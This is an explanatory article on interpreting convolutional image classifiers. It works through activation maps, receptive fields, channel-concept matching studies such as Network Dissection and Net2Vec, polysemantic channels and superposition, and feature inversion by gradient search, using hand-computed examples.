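# Class activation mapping and feature inversion: interpreting the deep layers of convolutional networks

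## Convolutional networks and their activation maps

Class activation mapping and feature inversion are two families of methods for interpreting convolutional neural networks, a kind of image-recognition program. Both deal with a network's deep layers, which are many steps of calculation away from the pixels, and both start from grids of numbers called activation maps. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford course lecture, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) date the dominance of convolutional networks in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020, with transformers, an architecture borrowed from language processing, taking over from 2021. Both families of methods come from the convolutional period, and their mathematics relies on how such a network is laid out.

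An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A convolutional classifier computes these scores through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, and training sets the numbers inside them.

### One filter, one map

A colour photograph 180 pixels on a side is stored as a block of 180 × 180 × 3 numbers, with one layer each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, over this block. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the result. This operation is called convolution, but *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning,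 points out that it is strictly cross-correlation, because a mathematical convolution flips the filter first. The difference doesn't affect the layer's output, since training with a true convolution would learn the same weights in flipped form.

The results keep the spatial layout of the image, and together they form the filter's activation map for that photograph. Many researchers call this a "feature map."

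A small example can be worked out by hand. The input is a 4 × 4 greyscale image, where 0 is black and 1 is white, showing a bright bar that stops short of the bottom edge. A 2 × 2 filter subtracts the pixel values on its left from those on its right, and the bias is zero.

```
image        filter      result        after ReLU
0 1 1 0      -1  1       2  0 -2       2  0  0
0 1 1 0      -1  1       2  0 -2       2  0  0
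0 1 1 0                  1  0 -1       1  0  0
0 0 0 0
```

In the top left corner the filter lies over a column of zeros and a column of ones, so the sum is −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. One step to the right it covers four ones, and the sum is 0. At the right-hand end, where the bar changes to black, the sum is −2. In the bottom row of the map, half of the filter lies over the black strip, so the sums are 1, 0 and −1. The map is 3 × 3 because a 2 × 2 filter fits into three positions along each side of a 4 × 4 image.

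The last grid shows the effect of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a step that follows most convolutional layers and replaces every negative number with zero. A nonlinear step of this kind is necessary because two convolutional layers in a row would otherwise amount to a single linear operation. In the example, the resulting map shows only where the image goes from dark to bright from left to right.

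The map can be shown as a picture by turning its values into shades of grey. If 0 becomes black and the largest value, 2, becomes white, the map is a black square with a white left-hand column that fades to mid-grey at the bottom. Software often rescales differently. The code in Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, another textbook chapter, subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128 and cuts off anything outside the range 0 to 255. On the small map above, this gives 239 for the twos, 162 for the one and 85 for the zeros, so places with no response are dark grey instead of black. The picture would be the same if every value in the map were a hundred times smaller. Brightness therefore shows where a filter responded most within one image, but not whether it responded more strongly than the filter in the next tile.

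Convolutional networks learn their filters from data. Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates this on a toy problem. It runs a hand-made edge filter with the weights 1 and −1 over a small image, then trains a second filter, starting from random weights, to reduce the squared difference between its map and the hand-made filter's map. After ten steps, one version of the code reached weights of 1.04 and −0.93. A real classifier gets much less guidance, because its training data give the right category for each photograph but no target map for any filter. The filters in the middle therefore learn whatever helps the final answer, and people have to inspect them after training to find out what they compute.

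### From the image to the last map

A layer has many filters, each of which produces one activation map. In Li and colleagues' example, six 5 × 5 × 3 filters pass over a 32 × 32 × 3 image and produce six 28 × 28 maps. These maps are stacked into a 28 × 28 × 6 block, which is the input to the next layer. A filter always spans the full depth of its input, so the next layer's filters must be six deep, and every filter from the second layer on combines all the maps of the layer below. "Channel" refers to a learned filter together with the activation map it produces.

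Strided convolution and pooling make the maps smaller in deeper layers. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. A 3 × 3 filter with stride 2 on a 7 × 7 input fits in three positions along each side and gives a 3 × 3 map. Pooling has no weights. Max pooling, the common kind, divides a map into blocks (usually 2 × 2) and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the width and height and makes the result slightly less sensitive to small shifts of the image. Many networks pad their input with a border of zeros so that convolution alone does not shrink it. With an input of width W, a filter of width K, padding P on each side and stride S, the map has width (W − K + 2P)/S + 1.

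All this lengthens the reach of each number. The receptive field of a position in an activation map is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer that is just the patch under the filter. With L convolutional layers of filter width K and stride 1, it is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide, which grows slowly; strides and pooling speed it up. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

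r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the filter or pooling width of layer l, and the s terms are the strides of the layers before it. Each layer widens the receptive field by (kₗ − 1) times the distance between its adjacent inputs in the original image.

For example, the cat-or-dog classifier in Deep Learning with Python passes a 180 × 180 image through five convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, separated by 2 × 2 max pooling. The formula gives the last two columns of the table.

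| Layer | Size of each map | Channels | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between neighbouring positions (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 178 × 178 | 32 | 3 × 3 | 1 |
| Convolution 2 | 87 × 87 | 64 | 8 × 8 | 2 |
| Convolution 3 | 41 × 41 | 128 | 18 × 18 | 4 |
| Convolution 4 | 18 × 18 | 256 | 38 × 38 | 8 |
| Convolution 5 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 78 × 78 | 16 |

By the fifth convolution, each map has 49 entries, and each entry depends on a square covering almost a fifth of the photograph. A common rule of thumb is to double the channels whenever pooling halves the grid's height and width. This halves the total number of values, because there are a quarter as many positions and twice as many channels. The rule therefore can't keep the total roughly constant, which is the purpose Birchfield (2026) gives for it in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. In this network, the image has 97,200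 values, and the count falls from about a million after the first convolution to 25,088 after the last.

Researchers usually display a whole layer at once. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that did this for live webcam video. It drew the fifth convolutional layer of their network as 256 grey-scale pictures of 13 × 13 pixels, one per channel, tiled into a 16 × 16 grid. A bright spot's position within a tile corresponds to a place in the image. The tiles themselves are in no meaningful order, because the order of the channels is arbitrary.

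### The head, the class score and its gradient

The head is the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, and it turns features into class scores. Older networks build it from fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with a separate weight for each input-output pair. A fully connected layer that takes the 25,088 numbers above as input and has 4,096 outputs, a typical size, would need more than 100 million weights.

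In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed a smaller head that uses global average pooling, which replaces each activation map with its average value, so that a map of any size becomes one number. The last layer of their network had exactly one channel per category, and the averages went straight into the softmax described below. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the network had an error rate of 10.41% with global average pooling, 11.59% with a fully connected layer in its place, and 10.88% with a fully connected layer and dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. The accuracy gain was modest, but they also argued that global average pooling is easier to interpret because it ties each map directly to a category, while fully connected layers act as a black box between the two.

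The cat-or-dog network uses a variant that has since become common. It averages its 512 maps into 512 numbers and then applies one small fully connected layer. For a class c the score is

S_c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂ + b

where aₖ is the average of map k and wₖ is the weight that training has given that channel for class c. This network has a single output, so its final layer contains 512 weights and a bias, 513 numbers in all.

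Class scores can be any number, positive or negative. When there are several classes the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The difference between score and probability matters when explaining an output. If "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 1, the probability of "cat" is 0.73. If the dog score drops to −1, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.95, although the evidence for a cat has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the scores when they generated images to represent a class. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less distinct.

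Many explanation methods use the gradient of a class score. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number the score depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The small map from earlier has an average of 5/9. If a head multiplies that average by a weight of 3, the score is 5/3, and the slope for each of the nine map positions is 3/9, or 1/3. The chain rule extends the calculation back to the pixels, as backpropagation does in training. The top left pixel has a slope of −1/3, because brightening it would weaken the edge. The top right pixel has a slope of zero, because it affects only a position whose value was −2 before the ReLU, and after a small change that value is still negative and the ReLU still sets it to zero.

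Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score for class c near a given image I₀ with a linear function, S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. Small changes to a pixel affect the score most where the entries of w are largest in absolute value, and plotting these absolute values gives a saliency map. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it may not predict the effect of removing a whole object, such as a cat, from the photograph.

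### ImageNet

Almost all the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The full database has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, by Birchfield's count. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition that had been held annually since 2010 on data drawn from it. According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "a model trained on ImageNet" typically refers to the classification task of the 2012 competition. That task has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, which are a rather skewed selection from the larger set.

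The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses. AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with 16.4% and started the general move to deep learning. VGG, which stacks many small 3 × 3 filters, reached 7.3% in 2014. ResNet reached 3.57% in 2015 by adding shortcuts around its layers, which allow it to be far deeper. Experiments on interpretation often use these three networks. For the classification task, they learn from labels that name what is in a photograph but don't give its location.

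### Two questions about a deep layer

A picture made from a deep layer can show which regions of the image supported a particular output, and by how much (attribution). It can instead show what information the layer retains about the image, whether or not the output depends on it.

The toy example shows the difference between attribution and the information a map retains. With the head that averages the map and multiplies by 3, the whole score comes from the left-hand column, where the bar begins, so a picture of that column gives a complete attribution at the level of the map. If the bar is widened to the right-hand border, so that the first three rows read 0 1 1 1, the filter gives 2, 0, 0 in the upper rows and 1, 0, 0 in the last, and after the ReLU the map is identical to the one before. The layer has therefore lost the information about whether the bar ends inside the image or runs off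 its edge, and no picture of which positions raised the score would reveal that loss.

A layer can also preserve information that does not affect the score for a class. For example, it might preserve the colour of the grass behind a dog in fine detail while the head gives the channels that carry it no weight for "dog". A reconstruction from the layer would then show green grass, but it would be a mistake to read the reconstruction as an explanation of the decision.

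Class activation mapping is an attribution method that weights and sums the deep maps into a heatmap of the regions that support a chosen class. Feature inversion concerns the information that a network's encoding of an image retains. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) asked how much of an image can be reconstructed using only this encoding.

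## Why activation maps become harder to read with depth: findings from 2012 to 2018

Researchers first tried to interpret deep layers by picking a channel, collecting the images that made it respond most strongly and naming what those images had in common. This often worked for AlexNet and closely related networks. It worked much less well when someone had a whole layer of maps for one photograph and wanted to know what the network had detected in it.

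### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

A first-layer filter is easy to look at. Each of its weights applies to the red, green or blue of some pixel, so the filter itself makes a tiny colour picture. The weights of later filters apply to other channels, and a picture of them means little. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got round this with a deconvolutional network, which runs the operations of a trained network in reverse and needs no training of its own. They passed an image through the network, chose one activation and set every other value in that layer to zero. Then they went down layer by layer, repeating three steps:

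1. **Unpool.** On the way up, the method notes where in each max-pooling block the largest value stood. These notes are called switches. On the way down, each value returns to its noted position and the rest of the block stays at zero.
2. **Rectify.** The values pass through a ReLU, as on the way up.
3. **Filter.** Each remaining value multiplies a copy of the filter laid over the positions it came from, and overlapping copies add up. In code this is a convolution with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally.

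In the small edge example from the previous section, the top left activation of 2 projects back to a 2 × 2 patch with −2 on the left and 2 on the right. The bottom left activation of 1 gives the same patch at half the strength, including a bright pixel in the bottom row, where the image is black. The filtering step reproduces the pattern the filter responds to without using anything from the image. In a real network, the projection still resembles part of the image because the switches differ from image to image.

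For each channel of their variant of AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation images and projected each one separately. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, and third-layer channels to textures such as mesh, or to text. Fourth-layer channels responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The projections sometimes showed what a channel was responding to when the photographs alone did not make it clear. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

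Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first layer held very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between, and its second layer showed artefacts caused by the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced the first layer's filter width from 11 pixels to 7 and its stride to 2, which improved classification.

Mahendran and Vedaldi objected that the method needs information from the intermediate layers as well as the activation itself, so it shows how an activation came about but not how much of the image one can recover from that activation alone. They also noted that Simonyan and colleagues had shown that the method amounts to a sensitivity analysis, related to the gradient.

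Yosinski and colleagues' live viewer shows these projections alongside the activation maps, the training images with the strongest responses and synthetic images that maximise a channel. For channel 151 of conv5, the fifth convolutional layer of a network almost identical to AlexNet, the top nine training images all show human faces, although ImageNet has no category for faces. In the viewer, the channel also responded to a cat and to lions. Channel 2's top nine images show dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket, which the top nine alone would not have shown. Yosinski and colleagues found the representations on some layers "surprisingly local", with separate detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces in conv4 and conv5.

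### A coarse grid with a wide field of view

So even when a deep channel has a recognisable function, its map for a given photograph may be hard to interpret, partly because of geometry. AlexNet takes a 227 × 227 pixel image. The receptive fields below come from Mahendran and Vedaldi, and the map sizes follow from the width formula in the previous section.

| Layer | Channels | Size of each map | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of the image's area |
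|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 | 0.2% |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 51 × 51 | 5% |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 × 99 | 19% |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 × 131 | 33% |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 163 × 163 | 52% |

A bright spot in conv1 depends on a patch of the image 11 pixels wide. The conv5 map has 169 positions, and each one away from the border depends on a region 163 pixels wide, its receptive field, which covers about half of the photograph's area. Neighbouring positions are only 16 pixels apart, so their receptive fields overlap almost entirely. When software enlarges the map to the size of the image, each position becomes a square about 17 pixels wide, which makes the map look far more precise than it is.

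The receptive field is only an upper limit on the image area that influences a map position, though. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from only the central 5 × 5 block of positions in each layer, and in some cases the recovered part of the image was much smaller than the block's full receptive field. The map does not show which part of the field mattered, and later experiments measured how poorly map positions can correspond to pixels.

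### Mostly dark tiles

Deeper maps also contain more zeros. In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) measured the share of activations that are exactly zero over the ImageNet validation images. The share generally rose with depth in both AlexNet and VGG, and VGG's upper layers were sparser than AlexNet's. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) found that between 31% and 52% of the values in the first four convolutional layers of VGG-16 were zero, compared with 93% in the thirteenth and last. However, the share fell from 87% in the tenth layer to 77% in the eleventh.

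When 93% of activations are zero, a 14 × 14 map has on average about 13 non-zero positions out of 196. Every channel could be responding in a few places, or a few channels could be responding in many places while most don't respond at all. Either way, someone who lays out all 512 maps for one photograph sees mostly blank tiles. Display software can also make the maps harder to read. The rescaling in Deep Learning with Python shows a single non-zero value on an otherwise empty 13 × 13 map as pure white on mid-grey, however small the value is.

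A dark channel may be redundant. To make networks smaller, Hu and colleagues removed the channels and fully connected neurons that were zero most often, then retrained what remained. After six rounds, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 had 390 channels instead of 512, and the first fully connected layer had 1,513 neurons instead of 4,096. Top-5 accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.8%, though some of that gain may come from the retraining, which the original network seems not to have had.

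A good detector would also produce mostly dark maps, since a channel for keyboards should be inactive on nearly every photograph. Yu and colleagues took the higher sparsity of VGG as a sign that it is better at removing irrelevant information. Reconstructions from AlexNet's fully connected layers later showed that inactive units can be informative too, because the pattern of which units are on and off carries much of the content.

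### What a bright spot leaves out

A bright region in a deep activation map shows that something is present but omits most of the detail about its appearance. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images and measured how much the features changed in the first and seventh layers of their network. Small changes to the images had a dramatic effect in the first layer and a much weaker one in the seventh. The network's output was stable when images were shifted or resized, but generally not when they were rotated.

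The seventh layer is fully connected and has no maps, but the face channel that Yosinski and colleagues found is an example from a convolutional layer. It responds to faces despite changes in scale, pose, lighting and context. Human, cat and lion faces all appear on its 13 × 13 grid as a blot in roughly the right place, without eyes or whiskers. Deep Learning with Python describes the whole network as an "information distillation pipeline", in which later activations contain less information about the particular image and more about its class.

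Some detail about parts persists in the fifth layer. Zeiler and Fergus took five frontal photographs of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each and checked whether the features changed in the same way from dog to dog. Their score is lower when the changes agree. In layer 5 it was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random spots. In layer 7 the scores were nearly equal, at 0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random spots. They suggest that the upper layers do more to tell breeds apart. Five photographs are very few, but the result fits the idea that a layer can respond consistently to an eye even if no one could draw the eye from one of its maps.

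A raw map also does not show whether the head uses it, or for which class, because that depends on the head's weights.

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded, at each position, the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the layer-5 map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the strongest map responded to the dog's face, and covering the face lowered both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". The top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier depended most on the wheel. In a picture with people and a dog, the strongest map responded to the human faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. These examples show that the map with the strongest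 response in a layer can be a poor guide to the classifier's decision, but three pictures do not establish how often this happens.

### Single channels against random directions

All the difficulties so far would remain if every channel had exactly one meaning. A further problem is that a feature may be distributed over many channels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single units have any special status at all. Write φ(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer. Looking for the images that most excite unit i means looking for the largest values of

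φ(x) · eᵢ

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which mixes all the units in random proportions, and looked at the images with the largest φ(x) · v.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units, called random directions. It used a small convolutional network for handwritten digits and AlexNet. For the digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for AlexNet also looked coherent for both single units and random directions. The paper concluded that single high-level units are no different from random combinations, and that the meaning lies in the space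 of activations as a whole.

The comparison relies on looking at rows of images, without a score. It still shows that a row of similar photographs is weak evidence that training gave their shared feature its own channel, because photographs with similar activations tend to rank near each other along almost any direction in activation space.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely individual channels match human-labelled concepts. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each channel, they found the threshold that its activations exceed only 0.5% of the time. They then enlarged the channel's maps to the size of the labels, marked the regions above the threshold and compared these with the outlines of every concept. They scored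 each match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the marked regions and the outlines share, divided by the area that either covers, with both areas totalled over the dataset.

A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the marked regions and the outlines of dogs each cover 100 units of area, an overlap of 8 is enough, because 8/192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

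Next they took the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation to them. A rotation mixes the channels without losing anything, and a head that first undoes it gives exactly the same outputs as before. Suppose that a layer has one channel for dogs and one for wheels. Rotating by 45 degrees turns them into

(dog + wheel)/√2 and (wheel − dog)/√2.

The two new channels together still hold all the information, but the first alone is not enough to distinguish a dog from a wheel.

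The rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it gradually. If single units were no different from random combinations, the number should have stayed about the same. Bau and colleagues used different networks and training data from Szegedy and colleagues, but the main difference is that they scored the match with named concepts. Their result deserves more weight, and it shows that training lines up many features with individual channels.

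Human raters found deep channels easier to name than shallow ones. For each channel, they saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. They confirmed an earlier human description for 57 of the 96 channels in conv1 (59%) and 194 of the 256 in conv5 (76%). This suggests that not all deep channels are unreadable. However, the 15 highlighted photographs provide context that a single activation map lacks, and they show only the channel's strongest responses.

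How well channels line up with concepts also depends on the network. ResNet had the most distinct detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on ImageNet. Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of distinct detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its channels more easily during training.

### How many channels a concept needs

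Network Dissection matches each channel to the concept it detects best. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started from the concept and asked how many channels are needed to detect it. They expected more than one because a layer has far fewer channels than there are things to recognise in a complex scene.

Using Broden and mainly an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, they learned a set of weights for each of 682 concepts with outlines. The weights combine the thresholded maps of a layer into one predicted mask:

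M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Aₖ(x) is the map of channel k for image x, and Tₖ is the level that the channel's activation exceeds 0.5% of the time. The square bracket is 1 where the map is above that level and 0 elsewhere. σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and positions where this value is above ½ belong to the mask. Setting one weight to 1 and all others to 0 gives the single-channel method, apart from a difference in scale, so the two methods can be compared directly. For a second task, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, Fong and Vedaldi averaged each map and learned weights on these averages for each of 1,189 concepts.

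In conv5, the weighted combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 76% of the concepts in the outlining task and 88% in the classification task. When channels were added in order of weight, outlining was best at 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification stopped improving at about 50 channels for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. These channel counts are a rough guide, because outlining of parts and materials got worse after its peak, which Fong and Vedaldi attributed to less stable training with more weights.

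Concepts are already distributed across channels in the early layers. In conv1 the combination matched or beat the best channel for 92% of the concepts in the outlining task, a larger share than in conv5, and for some colours combinations beat single channels by up to four times. A conv1 map is still readable because it resembles the photograph. Many of the failures in conv5 were concepts with few training examples, or tiny objects that are hard to outline on a coarse grid, so the lower share there doesn't show that deep features are less distributed. Resolution mattered in other networks too. The last layer of GoogLeNet, with 7 × 7 maps, did worse at outlining than VGG's with 14 × 14, while an earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 maps did better than VGG's.

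Fong and Vedaldi scored individual photographs as well as the dataset as a whole. For many photographs that contain a dog, the best single "dog" channel scored zero, often because no value in its map reached the threshold. They then picked examples at every tenth of the range of non-zero scores. Masks made from a combination of channels were informative for most examples, even near the bottom of the range, while masks from the single channel made sense only towards the top. A channel can therefore be correctly labelled "dog" based on its strongest responses and still have no activation above the threshold for a clear picture of a dog.

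A single channel can also respond to several concepts. About 15% of the conv1 channels were the best single channel for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task, and at least 30 in classification, while many channels were not the best for any concept. Sometimes the concepts that share a channel have an obvious common theme. For example, channel 66 of conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and a network would probably not need a separate detector for each.

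### Channels that respond to unrelated things

Other channels have no such theme. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. This channel responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Researchers usually call such a channel "polysemantic".

To rule out a hidden resemblance between clocks and cauliflowers, they examined which channels in the previous layer produced the response. The average contributions for the two classes had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same pattern. This is just under their cut-off of 0.5, but a second test supports the conclusion that the channel responds to two unrelated patterns. They split the channel in two by assigning each incoming connection to one class or the other. One half then responded to clocks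 about as strongly as the original channel and barely to cauliflowers, and the other half did the reverse. Across all the channels in the layer that met their criterion, the two halves averaged 114% and 125% of the original response on their own class and slightly negative values on the other.

Hesse and colleagues give two possible causes. A layer may represent features along directions that do not line up with its channels, as in the rotated dog-and-wheel example. Or it may represent more features than it has channels, which is called superposition, and then no rotation can give each feature its own channel.

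A toy case with three features and two channels shows how superposition can work. It uses the model from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in the notation of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026):

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, h holds the channel values, and y is an attempt to recover x from h. Training adjusts W and b to make y as close to x as possible. In this example, the features are a dog face, a flower and a wheel, and their directions in the plane of the two channels are 120 degrees apart: (0.5, 0.87) for the dog face, (0.5, −0.87) for the flower and (−1, 0) for the wheel. These directions are the columns of W, and b is zero.

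| In the image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Wᵀh (dog face, flower, wheel) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Flower | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Wheel | −1 | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Dog face and flower | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Two channels recover three features perfectly as long as only one is present at a time. The directions overlap, so each feature disturbs the estimates of the other two by −0.5, but the ReLU removes the disturbance. When a dog face and a flower appear together, both come out at half strength, and if all three appear the channels cancel to zero. The scheme therefore pays off for features that seldom occur together. For someone looking at the maps it is a nuisance. A value of 0.5 in channel 1 could mean a dog face or a flower, and only channel 2 can settle which. (Maps taken after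 a ReLU have no negative values, so a real layer would need a somewhat different arrangement.)

*Emergent phases of superposition* states that feature directions can all be at right angles to one another only if a layer has no more features than channels. With more features, some directions must overlap. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that, without a nonlinear step, this overlap would cause lasting interference between features.

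It is harder to establish whether real networks work this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers mostly indirect support. One of its models develops both clean and polysemantic neurons, as single layers of real networks often do. The paper expresses much less confidence that the exact geometry carries over. If a shortage of channels is the cause, wider layers should help, and an experiment by Bau and colleagues gives this some support. They tripled conv5 of an AlexNet to 768 channels and found detectors for many more concepts, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added little. They had also replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling, so the extra width may not account for the whole gain.

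Polysemantic units persist in newer networks. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) found them in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and gave dogs, violins and oceans as an example of what a single unit may respond to. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats mixed responses as common among individual neurons.

Tests with human subjects give a more favourable impression. Participants usually study images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it least, then decide which of two new images also excites it strongly. Guessing gives 50%. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports such an experiment on nine models, in which larger and more capable networks were not reliably easier to interpret. Participants were right 83% of the time for units of a ResNet-50 and 80% for units of ViT-B/32,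 a vision transformer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that participants could answer correctly by elimination, without understanding the unit. They repeated the task for the ResNet-50 and the transformer, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the transformer (1,840 trials).

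Relative to those baselines, informative examples raise accuracy by 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses the order of the two networks. These gains show that people learn something about single units from their strongest images. But the 83% is how often people chose correctly between two images, one of which excites the unit strongly, and not the share of units that have a single clear meaning. In their own comparison of six transformers, Colin and colleagues replaced single units with features that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, had extracted from combinations of units.

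## Reconstructing an image from its deep features, 2014 to 2016

Feature inversion takes all the numbers that a layer computed for a photograph and searches for an image that would produce the same ones. Nobody has to read the activation maps one at a time, and a feature distributed over fifty channels can show up in the reconstructed image even though it isn't visible in any single map.

Inverting features is difficult because many images may produce the same ones. Suppose a layer receives two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and passes on only the larger value, as max pooling does. If the output is 5, the input could have been any pair whose larger value is 5, such as (5, 0), (0, 5) or (5, 5). Each of these pairs is a pre-image of the output. The output doesn't show which pair produced it, so an inversion method needs an image prior, a preference for some kinds of image, to choose between them.

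Researchers published two ways of choosing a reconstruction in 2014 and 2015. When both are applied to the last layers of AlexNet, a search by gradient descent recovers fairly sharp fragments of the object but gets their colours and positions wrong, while a trained decoder recovers a blurred version of the photograph with roughly the right colours and positions.

### Searching for an image with matching features

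Mahendran and Vedaldi treat inversion as a search. With φ(x) again standing for the activations of an image x, and φ₀ for those of the photograph, the search looks for the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

The first term, the feature distance, adds up the squared differences between the two lists and divides the total by the squared length of φ₀, which puts layers with large and small activations on the same scale. The other two terms make up the image prior, and each λ sets the weight of its term.

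R_α, the alpha-norm term, keeps pixel values within a normal range. It is the sum of |xᵢ|^α over all pixel values, measured from the mean, with α = 6. Doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64, so the term hardly affects ordinary pixels but penalizes extreme ones heavily.

R_V is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

R_V(x) = Σᵢⱼ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2)

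The exponent β determines how large the penalty is for sudden changes relative to gradual ones. With β = 1, a jump from 0 to 10 between two neighbours adds 10 to the penalty, and so does the same rise in ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the jump adds 100 and the gradual rise still adds 10. The standard choice is β = 1, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it left spikes in the reconstructions at the points where strides and pooling sample the image. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

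In the two-pixel example, the penalty with β = 2 is (x₂ − x₁)². It is 25 for (5, 0) and (0, 5) and zero for (5, 5), so a smoothness prior favors (5, 5). These pixel values reproduce the feature exactly, even if the original pixels were (5, 0).

The search starts from random noise. At each step, the program runs the current image through the network, computes the sum above and uses backpropagation to find how it depends on each pixel. The weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. Each step also carries over 0.9 of the previous one, a standard device called momentum:

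μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E, x ← x + μ

Here E is the sum to be minimised, ∇E its gradient, μ the current step and η the learning rate. After a few hundred steps the program cuts η to a tenth of its value and continues until the image settles. Unlike a deconvolutional network, the method uses no information recorded from the intermediate layers, so everything in the result that is specific to the photograph has to come from φ₀.

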